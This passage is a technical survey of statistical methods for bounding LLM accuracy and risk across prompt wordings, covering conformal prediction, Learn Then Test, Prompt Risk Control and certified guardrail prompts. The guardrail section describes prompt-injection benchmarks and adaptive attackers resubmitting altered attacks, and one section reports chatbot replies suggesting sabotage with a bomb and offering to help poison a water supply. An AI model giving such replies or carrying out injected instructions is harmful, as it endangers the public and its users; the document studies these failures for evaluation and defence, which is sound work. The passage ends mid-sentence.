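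Rewording a question can change its prediction set even though the correct answer stays the same. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to make the sets more stable. The method generates six paraphrases of each multiple-choice question and runs the language model on all six. A small classifier, trained on the model's internal states and labelled questions, estimates the probability of every option. The method averages these estimates over the paraphrases and then sets a conformal cut-off.

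In the hardest test, calibration used the original wording, and a language model reworded only the test questions. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over five benchmarks and three random seeds, with a 90% target and six options per question.

| Basis of the score | Coverage | Options returned | Options added or removed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
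| Classifier, one wording | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier also trained on paraphrases, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| The same classifier, six paraphrases | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Nearly all of the reduction in set size comes from the classifier. Averaging over paraphrases mainly makes the sets more stable, but it isn't enough without the classifier. When the model's own probabilities were averaged over six paraphrases, coverage fell to 86.1% and rewording changed more options (0.58 on average).

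Coverage on individual benchmarks is less certain. For MMLU, the main results give 92.1%, while a separate check over three random seeds gives 85.5%. With about 3,000 test questions, the difference is too large for the choice of questions alone to explain.

The usual conformal guarantee applies if the calibration and test questions are both original or both reworded in the same way. If only the test questions are reworded, Xin and colleagues also require that paraphrasing a reworded question give the same distribution of paraphrases as paraphrasing the original. A paraphraser that changes one word at a time breaks this condition, because paraphrasing a reworded question can produce a version that differs from the original by two words.

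Xin and colleagues also bound the effect of small violations. If the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, coverage changes by at most $m\varepsilon$ for $m$ paraphrases. With six paraphrases, a difference of one percentage point could lower coverage by six points. They don't show that their own pipeline meets even the relaxed condition for a useful $\varepsilon$, and they state that the guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary rewriting at test time.

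The method is also slow. On one Nvidia B200 processor, it took 22.7 to 83.4 times as long as running the model once, and generating the paraphrases accounted for 67% to 97% of that time. A team that knows how an upstream system will reword its users' questions can reword its calibration questions the same way. This restores exchangeability without the extra condition and works with any conformal score.

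## When each phrasing's score is itself an estimate

Most of the bounds so far treat a phrasing's score as exact. In a crossed design, a phrasing's true accuracy is an average over all the messages customers might send, and the team can only estimate it from a finite test. Random variation in the model's answers and grading mistakes add further error.

### Noise lowers the sample minimum

Suppose 100 phrasings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the team tests each one on 100 fresh messages, grading every answer right or wrong. The observed accuracies then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points. Any one phrasing has only a 1.1% chance of scoring 70% or lower, but by the law of the sample minimum, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 100 does. So the lowest observed accuracy is typically near 70%, even though the wording makes no difference.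 With 1,000 messages per phrasing, it would be near 77%, and with 10,000, near 79%.

The team can check for this by retesting the lowest-scoring phrasing on fresh messages. In this example, its score would rise to about 80%. The retest gives an unbiased estimate for that phrasing, but it can't show whether another phrasing is worse and scored higher by luck in the first test.

The team can also estimate how much of the spread between phrasings is noise. Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give the relation for $Q$ independent answers per phrasing, where $\theta$ is a phrasing's true accuracy and $S$ its observed accuracy:

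$$\text{Var}(S)=\text{Var}(\theta)+\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{Q}.$$

Suppose the phrasings' observed accuracies, each measured on 100 messages, average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Because variances add, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 3 points (5² − 4² = 3²). This corrects the spread but not the minimum, which also depends on the shape of the distribution.

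When every phrasing is tested on the same messages, an easy set raises all the scores together, so it doesn't make one phrasing look worse than another. If the model got each message right or wrong regardless of the wording, all 100 phrasings would have the same observed accuracy, but it could still be several points away from 80%.

Repeating the same messages removes only some of the error. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, split the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. For $n$ questions and $k$ random answers to each, it is

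$$\frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance of a correct answer and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that chance between questions. More answers per question shrink only the first part. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% on MuSR, a reasoning test of 756 questions. Its standard error would be about 1.65 points with one answer per question and was 1.00 with 50. By the formula, no number of answers could reduce it much below 0.98. For the same number of answers, new questions always reduce the error at least as much as repeated ones.

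Zhang and colleagues also compared single runs of each benchmark with the same wording and questions. On MuSR, the best and worst runs of Llama 3.1 8B differed by 8.2 points. If each run had used a different phrasing, researchers might have attributed that gap to the wording. On GSM8K the gap was 18.6 points, far more than independent errors on 1,319 questions should produce, so something other than random variation in the answers probably affected at least one of those runs.

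### More messages don't replace more phrasings

Testing 20 phrasings on 1,000 messages each produces 20,000 responses but only 20 draws from the population of phrasings. By the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, up to 13.9% of that population may be worse than the worst phrasing tested, however many messages the team uses.

The extra messages do reduce the noise in each score, so a useful bound has to account for both numbers. One can build it in two steps, each using half of the permitted error.

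The first step puts a lower limit on the true accuracy of every tested phrasing. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1, limits the chance that an average over $N$ independent messages is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more to $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For $V$ phrasings, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $V$ times as large. Setting that equal to $\delta_1$ gives

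$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V/\delta_1)}{2N}}.$$

The second step applies the zero-failure bound to the true accuracies. With probability at least $1-\delta_2$, at most a fraction $1-\delta_2^{1/V}$ of the population has a lower true accuracy than the tested phrasing whose true accuracy is lowest. The team doesn't know which phrasing this is or its true accuracy, but by the first step that accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ below the lowest observed accuracy.

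With 100 phrasings, 1,000 messages each and $\delta_1=\delta_2=0.025$, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 3.6% of phrasings have a true accuracy more than 0.064 below the lowest observed accuracy. Spreading the same 100,000 responses over more phrasings would lower the 3.6% but raise the 0.064.

| Phrasings | Messages per phrasing | Margin below the observed minimum | Share of phrasings that may be lower still |
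|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.026 | 16.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.064 | 3.6% |
| 500 | 200 | 0.157 | 0.7% |

Noise lowers the sample minimum on average, which makes the margin unnecessary when many phrasings have similar accuracy. The margin is still needed when one phrasing is much less accurate than the rest. If 99 tested phrasings have a true accuracy of 90% and one has 60%, the lowest score almost always comes from the 60% phrasing, and that score is above 60% about half the time.

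For right-or-wrong grading, exact binomial limits are tighter than those from Hoeffding's inequality. If the observed minimum is 0.80, they reduce the margin from 0.064 to about 0.05.

A team can get an even tighter bound by using fresh messages for every phrasing. The observed accuracies are then independent draws, so with 95% confidence at most 3.0% of phrasings would score below the observed minimum in a test of the same kind. A phrasing whose true accuracy is at least 0.04 below that minimum would score below it at least 95.9% of the time. Such phrasings therefore make up at most 3.0/0.959, or 3.1%, of the population. This argument fails when all phrasings share the same messages, because an easy set could raise all 100 scores at once. The two-step bound remains valid, since adding error probabilities doesn't require independent errors.

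### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Sometimes the team needs a bound on the score of a single answer rather than on the share of poor phrasings. Suppose a customer will write a new phrasing and send one message with it, and the team has scores for several other phrasings on many messages. The conformal rank rule from the previous section may not give a valid bound if the team applies it to all these scores pooled together.

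The pooled scores aren't exchangeable with the new one, because scores from the same phrasing tend to be similar and the new score comes from a different phrasing. As an extreme case, suppose the team tests ten phrasings on 100 messages each, and each phrasing gets the same score on every message. The 95% rule sets the bound at the 50th-lowest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to the worst phrasing. A new phrasing scores below that with probability 1 in 11, so the bound fails 9.1% of the time instead of 5%. The 99% rule uses the tenth-lowest score, which is the same number, so its bound also fails 9.1% of the time instead of 1%.

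Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, model such data in two layers. Each group, here a phrasing, is an independent draw from a population of groups, and the scores within a group are independent draws from that group's distribution. Their simplest valid method selects one score at random from each group and applies the ordinary rank rule to the selected scores. It discards most of the data, so the result can depend heavily on which scores it selects.

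Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep every score. They require only *hierarchical exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the phrasings, or the scores within any phrasing, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives each of $K$ phrasings a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its scores. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to the worst possible score, which stands in for the untested phrasing. The 95% bound is the highest value with at most 5% of the weight below it.

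With 39 phrasings and 100 messages each, the placeholder takes up 2.5% of the weight. That leaves 2.5% of the 5% for observed scores, which is equivalent to 100 scores, so the bound is the 101st-lowest of the 3,900 scores. Pooling would use the 195th-lowest. With fewer than 19 phrasings, the placeholder alone exceeds 5% and the bound is zero, however many messages the team tests.

The new answer scores at or above the bound with probability at least 95%, for any number $K$ of phrasings. If scores from different phrasings never tie, the probability is at most $95\%+2/(K+1)$, so it approaches 95% as phrasings are added.

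Lee and colleagues compared methods on artificial data with a target of 80%. They used half of the groups to fit a prediction model and the other half to calibrate it. "Averaging the groups" below is another method from Dunn and colleagues. It leaves out the placeholder and gives each group equal weight.

| Method | Coverage and interval width, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Coverage and interval width, 50 calibration groups of 5 |
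|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5%, 5.42 | 81.3%, 3.84 |
| Averaging the groups | 76.6%, 4.36 | 79.5%, 3.69 |
| One score per group | 81.8%, 4.82 | 80.5%, 3.85 |

Averaging the groups fell short of 80% with ten groups, as expected without the placeholder. Dunn and colleagues had proved this method valid only as the number of groups grows, and Lee and colleagues showed that its shortfall for $K$ groups is at most $80\%/(K+1)$, or about 7 points for ten groups. With 50 groups, the methods performed almost the same.

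The guarantee applies to one new answer under one new phrasing. It doesn't bound that phrasing's average accuracy, and 95% coverage can mean that every phrasing fails on 5% of messages or that 5% of phrasings fail on all of them. The two-step bound separates these cases. If the answers within a group are repeated measurements for the same input, Lee and colleagues also offer a version that limits how much failure rates differ between inputs, but it gives wider intervals than the original when the prediction model is poor.

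A team often has a few results for the new phrasing before it needs a bound. It can't simply add them to the calibration data, because the new group's size depends on when the team stopped to look, while the sizes of the other groups don't. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, restore the symmetry by borrowing a size:

1. Keep the earlier phrasings that have more scores than the new one.
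2. Pick one of them at random, treat the new phrasing as if it had the same number of scores, and drop the picked phrasing from the calibration data.
3. Use the first half of the new phrasing's scores to adjust the prediction to it, and adjust the predictions for the other phrasings in the same way.
4. Weight the remaining scores as before, with the worst possible value in place of each score that the new phrasing still lacks.

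The result has the intended coverage for finite samples if a group's size is independent of its scores. The placeholder's weight hardly shrinks at first. With 20 earlier phrasings of 100 messages each and ten messages for the new one, it is 4.7%, compared with 4.8% in the original method. Most of the benefit must therefore come from adjusting the prediction to the new phrasing. Once the new phrasing has at least 19 scores, the team can also apply the ordinary rank rule to those scores alone and get a 95% bound above zero.

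### Estimating the distribution from a few answers each

Testing 100 phrasings on 1,000 messages requires 100,000 answers, and several methods are designed to estimate the distribution of accuracy across phrasings from far fewer. Simply averaging each phrasing's results doesn't work with so little data. With 200 answers spread evenly over 100 phrasings, each phrasing has two. If every phrasing were 80% accurate, about four of them would have two wrong answers and an estimated accuracy of zero.

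PromptEval, the 2024 method of Maia Polo and colleagues, reduces this noise by combining information across phrasings and examples. It models the chance that template $i$ gets example $j$ right as

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ describes how good the template is and $\beta_j$ how hard the example is. Some versions calculate $\theta_i$ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text. To choose which cells of the grid to test, the method repeatedly takes a template with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with one of the least-used examples. It then fits the model and fills in the untested cells with predicted probabilities.

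On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 200 answers were about 1.15% of the full grid. Maia Polo and colleagues found that this many answers were usually enough to estimate the median template's score accurately, but that extreme quantiles needed more. Low scores are harder to estimate partly because a linear formula based on a template's features can't account for a poor result caused by something those features don't capture. The formula then gives that template a score too close to the others.

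They prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and examples both grow, if the logistic model is exactly right. The theorem gives no error limit for a particular budget, and its true quantiles are those of a fixed pool of templates. If the 100 templates were a random sample from a larger population, the team would still need the counting bound to cover that population. Even if the team knew every score exactly, that bound would give the second-lowest score as a 95% lower bound on the population's 5% quantile.

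Tironi and colleagues model the phrasings but not the individual examples. They assume that the phrasings' true accuracies follow a mixture of one to four beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, and that each phrasing's number of correct answers is binomial. They choose the mixture that makes the observed counts most likely, with a penalty for extra components.

They compared it with PromptEval by hiding most of the answers in full grids of results. The table gives the average error over all quantiles, in percentage points. LMentry is a set of simple language tasks.

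| Benchmark | Answers used | PromptEval, answers only | PromptEval with features | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 8.53 | 5.90 | 3.68 |
| MMLU | 1,500 | 3.11 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 300 | 8.67 | 3.70 | 5.25 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,500 | 4.76 | 2.06 | 2.60 |
| LMentry | 300 | 8.91 | 5.51 | 6.58 |
| LMentry | 1,500 | 4.84 | 5.08 | 3.20 |

In every row, the mixture was more accurate than the version of PromptEval that uses the same information. It was usually more accurate at the 5% quantile too, but on LMentry it was less accurate at every budget.

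Small budgets also have a limit that no fitting method can overcome. Tironi and colleagues point out that with $m$ answers per item, the counts depend only on the first $m$ moments of the distribution of true accuracy. With two answers, these are equivalent to its mean and variance. Consider two populations:

- In the first, half of the phrasings are 90% accurate and half are 70% accurate.
- In the second, one phrasing in 26 is 30% accurate and the others are 82% accurate.

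Both populations have a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.01. If each phrasing gets two independent answers on fresh messages, then in both populations 65% of phrasings get both right, 30% get one right and 5% get none. Even with a million phrasings, the team couldn't tell from these counts whether the worst accuracy was 70% or 30%. Any estimate of the low end would come from the assumed shape of the curve. With 300 answers on MMLU's 100 templates, each template has three answers, so the data determine only one more moment.

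Tironi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the prompt quantiles. They do give them for a different use of their model, estimating how often a system succeeds over many attempts at a task, but those intervals rely on a large-sample approximation and treat the number of mixture components as known. So neither their method nor PromptEval provides a finite-sample guarantee for the low end. The two-step bound provides one for phrasings, and hierarchical conformal prediction provides one for single answers. PromptEval and the method from Tironi and colleagues are more useful for planning, such as deciding whether a full test is worth running.

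### Low scores that come from the scoring rule

All of these methods treat the grader's marks as correct. If a grader marks correct answers wrong more often under some phrasings than others, collecting more messages makes the estimated scores more precise but does not remove this bias.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of models' sensitivity to prompt wording comes from grading. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and graded the results in two ways. The first, for multiple-choice questions, checked which option the model assigned the highest probability, regardless of what it wrote. The second gave the written answer to a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether it matched the correct one.

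On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the first rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the second rule, with the judge grading, its accuracy averaged about 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The sample minimum under the first rule would therefore have been no better than guessing among four options, even though the model answered most questions correctly according to the judge.

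A program can also score answers reliably without a judge model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used one that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its results were about as stable as the judge model's. The trouble on ARC-Challenge came from a rule that fitted some templates better than others.

The choice of judge can also add to the spread in scores across templates. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 0.020 when it graded its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. If a single template caused the higher figure, that template scored about 7 points below the rest, and changing the judge alone would have moved the sample minimum by roughly that much.

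The wording still affected whether individual questions were answered correctly. For each benchmark, human annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Random sampling doesn't explain the changes, since the models always chose the most probable next word. Average scores can stay stable despite such changes. Hua and colleagues therefore give good reason to distrust a very low average score on the worst template, but much less reason to distrust a low average of each question's worst score across templates.

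The right grader depends on how the answer will be used. If a customer reads it, an unusual format does little harm, and a strict grader that rejects answers for their format understates the tool's accuracy. If a program reads the answer and crashes on an unusual format, the strict grader measures the real failure rate.

To bound accuracy as a person would judge it, the team can subtract an allowance for grading errors. If the grader wrongly accepts at most 2% of answers under every phrasing, true accuracy is at most 0.02 below graded accuracy, and the team can add 0.02 to the margin of the two-step bound. The allowance has to hold for the phrasings with the lowest true accuracy, so an error rate measured on typical answers isn't enough. Those phrasings may produce the kinds of answers the team has checked least.

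## Choosing among candidate prompts with a guarantee

The team with the summarising tool usually has several instructions to certify. It tests them all on customers' messages and ships the one that does best. The team is now choosing among instructions and sampling messages, so each instruction has its own failure rate over the population of messages.

The instruction that looks safest in a test does so partly because of luck. Suppose the team has 20 instructions, each of which fails on 10% of messages, and tests each one on its own sample of 100 messages. The lowest of the 20 observed failure rates averages 4.8%. If the best instruction fails on four messages or fewer, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is at most 8.9%, which is below the true 10%. A single instruction has a 2.4% chance of failing on so few messages, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 38%.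 The bound is therefore too optimistic when the team uses the test results to pick the instruction, although it is valid for an instruction picked beforehand.

If the team tests all 20 instructions on the same 100 messages, the error depends on how much their failures overlap. Instructions that always fail on the same messages are in effect a single candidate, so choosing among them adds no error. The team can't assume this much overlap, so it needs a method that works for any amount.

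### A fresh sample or a smaller share of δ

The simplest remedy is for the team to pick the best instruction on one sample and then test only that instruction on a fresh certification sample. The ordinary bound applies because the team made its choice before seeing the new messages. If the instruction fails on none of them, 59 new messages are enough to certify a failure rate below 5%.

The team can instead use a single sample for both purposes and divide δ among the candidates. With 20 instructions and δ = 0.05, each bound may be false with probability 0.0025. The chance that any of them is false is at most the sum, 0.05, even if the instructions are tested on the same messages. Each instruction now has to handle 117 messages without a failure.

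| Candidates | Share of δ for each | Messages needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 117 |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 194 |

The number of messages needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate instructions. The number of answers grows much faster because the model has to answer every message under every candidate, which comes to 2,340 answers for 20 candidates.

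The better remedy depends on how many of the candidates are good. Suppose the team has 117 messages with reference summaries, and only one of its 20 instructions has a failure rate as low as 1%. If the team uses 58 messages to find that instruction and 59 to certify it, the instruction passes 55% of the time, provided the first 58 messages identify it. If the team divides δ instead, the instruction has to pass all 117 messages, which happens 31% of the time. But if all 20 instructions have a failure rate of 1% and fail independently, dividing δ almost always certifies at least one of them, while testing one chosen instruction on a fresh sample still succeeds only 55% of the time.

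### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed the division of δ into a general method for choosing any setting of a model:

1. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its average loss is above the target, $\alpha$.
2. Calculate a *p-value*, which limits how likely a candidate above the target would be to do at least this well on the sample. For 117 messages with no failures and a target of 5%, it is $0.95^{117}$, or just under 0.0025.
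3. Certify every candidate whose p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified candidate meets the target. Because this guarantee covers all of them at once, the team can choose among them however it likes, even by a second measurement on the same messages. For example, it could ship the certified instruction with the most readable summaries. The guarantee on failures would still hold, but that instruction's readability score would again be partly luck, so the team shouldn't quote it as if it had tested only that instruction.

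Learn Then Test doesn't require the loss to move in one direction as the setting changes, so it works for choosing prompt wordings as well as cut-offs.

Dividing δ equally is often stricter than necessary, because candidates with similar results tend to be right or wrong together. Angelopoulos and colleagues got much better results in their experiments from *fixed sequence testing*. A team using this method lists its instructions in order before looking at the certification data. It then tests each in turn with the full 5% allowance, stopping at the first that doesn't pass. A false certificate is possible only if the first bad instruction on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A sample of 59 messages is therefore enough for a list of any length.

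The drawback is that a good instruction listed after a bad one will usually go untested. The team would also have to order its instructions using separate data, such as a pilot test. It can start at several places on the list and divide δ among them. A more general version gives each instruction a share of δ at the start and, whenever one passes, moves its share to others.

### Prompt Risk Control

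Zollo and colleagues' *Prompt Risk Control* framework applies these ideas to language models. It takes a set of candidate prompts, a model, a validation set of user inputs, a loss function with a known maximum, a risk measure, a target $\alpha$ and an error probability $\delta$. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with a commercial model whose internals are secret, as long as the provider doesn't change the model without notice.

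The result is a *risk-controlling prompt set* $\hat P$, which satisfies

$$P\big(R(p)\le\alpha\ \text{ for every } p \text{ in } \hat P\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $R(p)$ is the risk of prompt $p$ and the probability is over draws of the validation set. The set can be empty, in which case the team has to improve its prompts or its model, or relax the target.

The loss measures one answer, while the risk summarises the losses of the whole population. The team can choose from several families of risk measure:

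- For the mean loss, the framework uses Learn Then Test.
- For quantiles and tail means, it uses Quantile Risk Control.
- For inequality between users, it uses related bounds on measures such as the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same loss and approaches 1 when a few people bear nearly all of it. It can also bound the difference in median loss between two groups, such as men and women.

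The team can then pick the certified prompt with the lowest bound, or use the same validation data to score the certified prompts on something else, such as helpfulness. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organisation with 25 candidates, made by pairing each of five system prompts with each of five sample exchanges. The framework removes those that might produce too much toxic text, and the organisation ships the most helpful of the rest.

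The definition requires the bounds to hold for all certified prompts together. The main description of the algorithm reads as if it were enough to calculate a 95% bound for each prompt and keep the prompts whose bounds are below the target, but this doesn't meet that requirement. In a later discussion, which is an appendix in the conference version, Zollo and colleagues also require a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides δ by the number of tests, counting each pairing of a prompt with a loss function as one test. Their proof for inputs that differ from the validation set also treats one prompt at a time and adds up the error probabilities when there are several.

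### The three experiments

The experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, so their results are now useful as demonstrations of the method. In the first experiment, which didn't involve choosing among prompts, Zollo and colleagues bounded the average loss of one system prompt for Code Llama 7B on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The loss on each exercise was 0 if at least one of ten generated programs passed all the tests, and 1 otherwise. In each of 100 trials, they calculated 95% bounds from 500 randomly chosen exercises and compared them with the average loss on the rest.

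Hoeffding's inequality adds a fixed margin, here 5.5 percentage points, to the observed loss. The sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also use, gave bounds closer to the held-out average. When every loss is 0 or 1, the Clopper–Pearson bound is at least as tight as either. The result also applies only to a user who can generate ten programs and test them all, and someone who asks for a single program will see more failures.

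The task in the second experiment was to choose a system prompt for a chatbot using Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11.3 billion parameters. There were 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 validation messages from a public Anthropic dataset. The target was a toxicity score of at most 0.05 at the 92.5% quantile, with 95% confidence. Detoxify rated toxicity, and a separate reward model rated helpfulness.

On held-out messages, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness missed the toxicity target, while the most helpful certified prompt met it. The first prompt's reply at the 92.5% quantile suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb, but the model refused to answer the same question when given the certified prompt.

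Zollo and colleagues don't state whether they divided δ among the 20 prompts here, but doing so would make little difference with 3,500 messages. By simple counting, a team could certify a single prompt if no more than about 6.7% of its sampled replies scored above 0.05. If δ were divided among 20 prompts, the limit for each would fall to about 6.3%.

The loss function is a greater weakness. Detoxify scores only the reply, not the question, for obscenity, threats, insults and similar language. In a sample exchange from Zollo and colleagues, a user asks how to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot politely offers to help. Such a reply can be dangerous and still get a low toxicity score. Even with a perfect classifier, the certificate would allow 7.5% of replies to be toxic to any degree.

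The third experiment involved choosing a prompt for Falcon 40B Instruct to summarise patients' medical questions. The loss was based on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference, and the target was a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33 for the losses. With 500 validation questions, the best-scoring prompt on ROUGE-L among those certified to meet the target had more evenly spread losses than the best prompt overall, but its summaries were worse on average.

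The Gini coefficient can be low even when the summaries are bad. If half of the patients have a loss of 0.2 and half have 0.6, the coefficient is 0.25. If the better summaries get worse, so that every patient has a loss of 0.6, the coefficient falls to 0. A team that bounds the Gini coefficient should therefore also bound the mean loss or the tail mean.

Zollo and colleagues also report a case where the method was of little use. With Llama 2 7B on two sets of news articles, the ROUGE-L scores were only about 0.15 to 0.20. The losses were so close to 1 that the bounds, especially those on the tail, could provide almost no information.

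### A certificate for one wording

Prompt Risk Control certifies one fixed system prompt, not its rewordings. In the chatbot experiment, the prompt that missed the toxicity target and the one that met it both opened by describing a helpful chatbot. They differed mainly in the next sentence, where the failing prompt mentioned accuracy, wisdom and friendliness and the passing one mentioned positivity, knowledge and kindness. Few people would have predicted the result from reading the prompts. If an engineer makes even small wording changes to a certified prompt before launch, the team should test it again.

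Certifying 20 candidate prompts doesn't normally support a claim about a 21st, because their writers didn't draw them at random from any distribution.

An exception is possible if the candidates are independent draws from a prompt generator. Suppose the team draws 20 prompts and certifies all 20 jointly with 95% confidence. By the zero-failure bound, at most 13.9% of the generator's prompts miss the target. This holds with 90% confidence, because the bound adds another 5% chance of error. If the team certifies only some of the 20, it can count the rest as failures and use the Clopper–Pearson bound. The result is a guarantee about rewordings, but it is much weaker than the guarantee for any single certified prompt.

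### Certifying prompts for a guardrail

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to *guardrails*, filters that check what goes into or comes out of an AI system. The guardrail is an ordinary language model instructed in its system prompt to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Developers can't see the probabilities behind many commercial models' answers, so they have no probability cut-off to adjust, and the main thing they can change is the wording of the system prompt.

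The aim is to allow as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks at or below a target. The first of their two methods, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), has four steps:

1. An automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 candidate prompts using training data only.
2. The guardrail runs with each prompt on a separate certification sample.
3. The method calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks, with δ divided by 20, and keeps the prompts whose bound is at or below the target.
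4. It returns the one that allowed the most harmless messages in the certification sample, or no prompt if none qualified.

The training and certification data have to be separate because the optimiser could otherwise fit its prompts to the very attacks that certify them.

The correction makes certification much stricter when there are few attacks to test on. Deepset, a public collection of attempts to override a model's instructions, provided 149 attacks for certification. Jawad and colleagues set δ to 0.10, which leaves 0.005 for each prompt. To be certified at a 10% target, a prompt can then miss at most five attacks (3.4%), compared with nine if it were the only candidate.

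The final step, choosing the certified prompt that allows the most harmless documents, also has a loose guarantee. With 897 harmless documents for certification and an additional 10% chance of error, the share of harmless documents that the chosen prompt allows is at most 11.6 percentage points below the best certified prompt's share.

### Searching with the certification data

CPS can only certify prompts that the optimiser has written, so the second method, CRISP, uses certification results to guide the writing of new ones. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites one certified prompt to block fewer harmless messages and one uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks.

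Dividing δ among the prompts tested would no longer be valid, because the certification data influence which prompts those are. CRISP controls this influence by limiting the information the search receives. For each prompt, CRISP first calculates an upper bound on missed attacks from the training data, and rejects the prompt if that bound is above the target. Otherwise, it calculates the same bound from the certification data. If the training bound is higher, the search receives only that bound and confirmation that the check succeeded. If not, the search receives a rounded estimate from the certification data, and later checks become stricter.

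Because so little information is released, before seeing the certification data one could in principle list every possible sequence of results and the prompt the search would write next after each. The data only determine which sequence occurs. The proof divides δ among all the prompts on this list, including those the search never reaches.

The allowance shrinks quickly. With δ = 0.10, the first check gets 0.037 and the third at most 0.004, less than the 0.005 that CPS gives every prompt. Each prompt must also pass the training bound at the same level. Deepset's training data contain only 58 attacks, so after four checks even a prompt that catches them all can't qualify for a 10% target.

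The main experiments used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini as guardrails. The table gives results on held-out data from BIPIA, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions inside ordinary documents. Each cell shows the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless documents allowed.

| Guardrail model | Target | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% |
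| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | None certified | 1%, 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | None certified | 14%, 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its target. The simple prompt that both methods started from missed 60% of attacks with GPT-4o mini and 38% with GPT-5.4 mini. Across BIPIA and Deepset, CPS certified no prompt in four of 12 cases, while CRISP always found one. But when both succeeded at the 10% target, CPS let through far more of the harmless documents, so the adaptive search is not always the better choice.

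A single division of the data can't show how often the method fails, so Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random divisions of BIPIA, using GPT-4o mini. With a 20% target, it certified a prompt in 49 of them, and none of those prompts exceeded the target on held-out data. With a 30% target, it succeeded in all 50. The average rates of missed attacks were 9% and 15%, well below the targets, which suggests that the method is conservative. But the 50 divisions draw on the same pool of documents, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent samples.

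The certificate also assumes that an attacker tries each attack once. In a separate test, Jawad and colleagues let the attacker submit up to 100 altered versions of each attack and counted the attack as successful if any version got through. Prompts from two ordinary optimisers let through 80% of the attacks. The CRISP prompt for the 10% target let through at most 7%, but this test included only 30 attacks. The same prompt also blocked 42% of harmless documents in the main experiment.

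## Extrapolating to prompts rarer than any in the sample

If a team tests 1,000 prompts and none fail, counting failures gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A tool that receives 100,000 prompts could still fail on 300 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. A team that can't run that many can assume that the tail of the distribution has a particular shape, fit that shape to its worst results, and extend it to rarer prompts.

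If the team assumes a shape for the tail, 1,000 results are enough to forecast the worst prompt in 100,000, but the forecast no longer has a distribution-free guarantee. The team can still calculate a confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for error in the assumed shape.

### Extreme value theory

Hydrologists use *extreme value theory* to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a shorter record. Its central theorem concerns the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. If that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a stable distribution as $n$ grows, the limit must have the form

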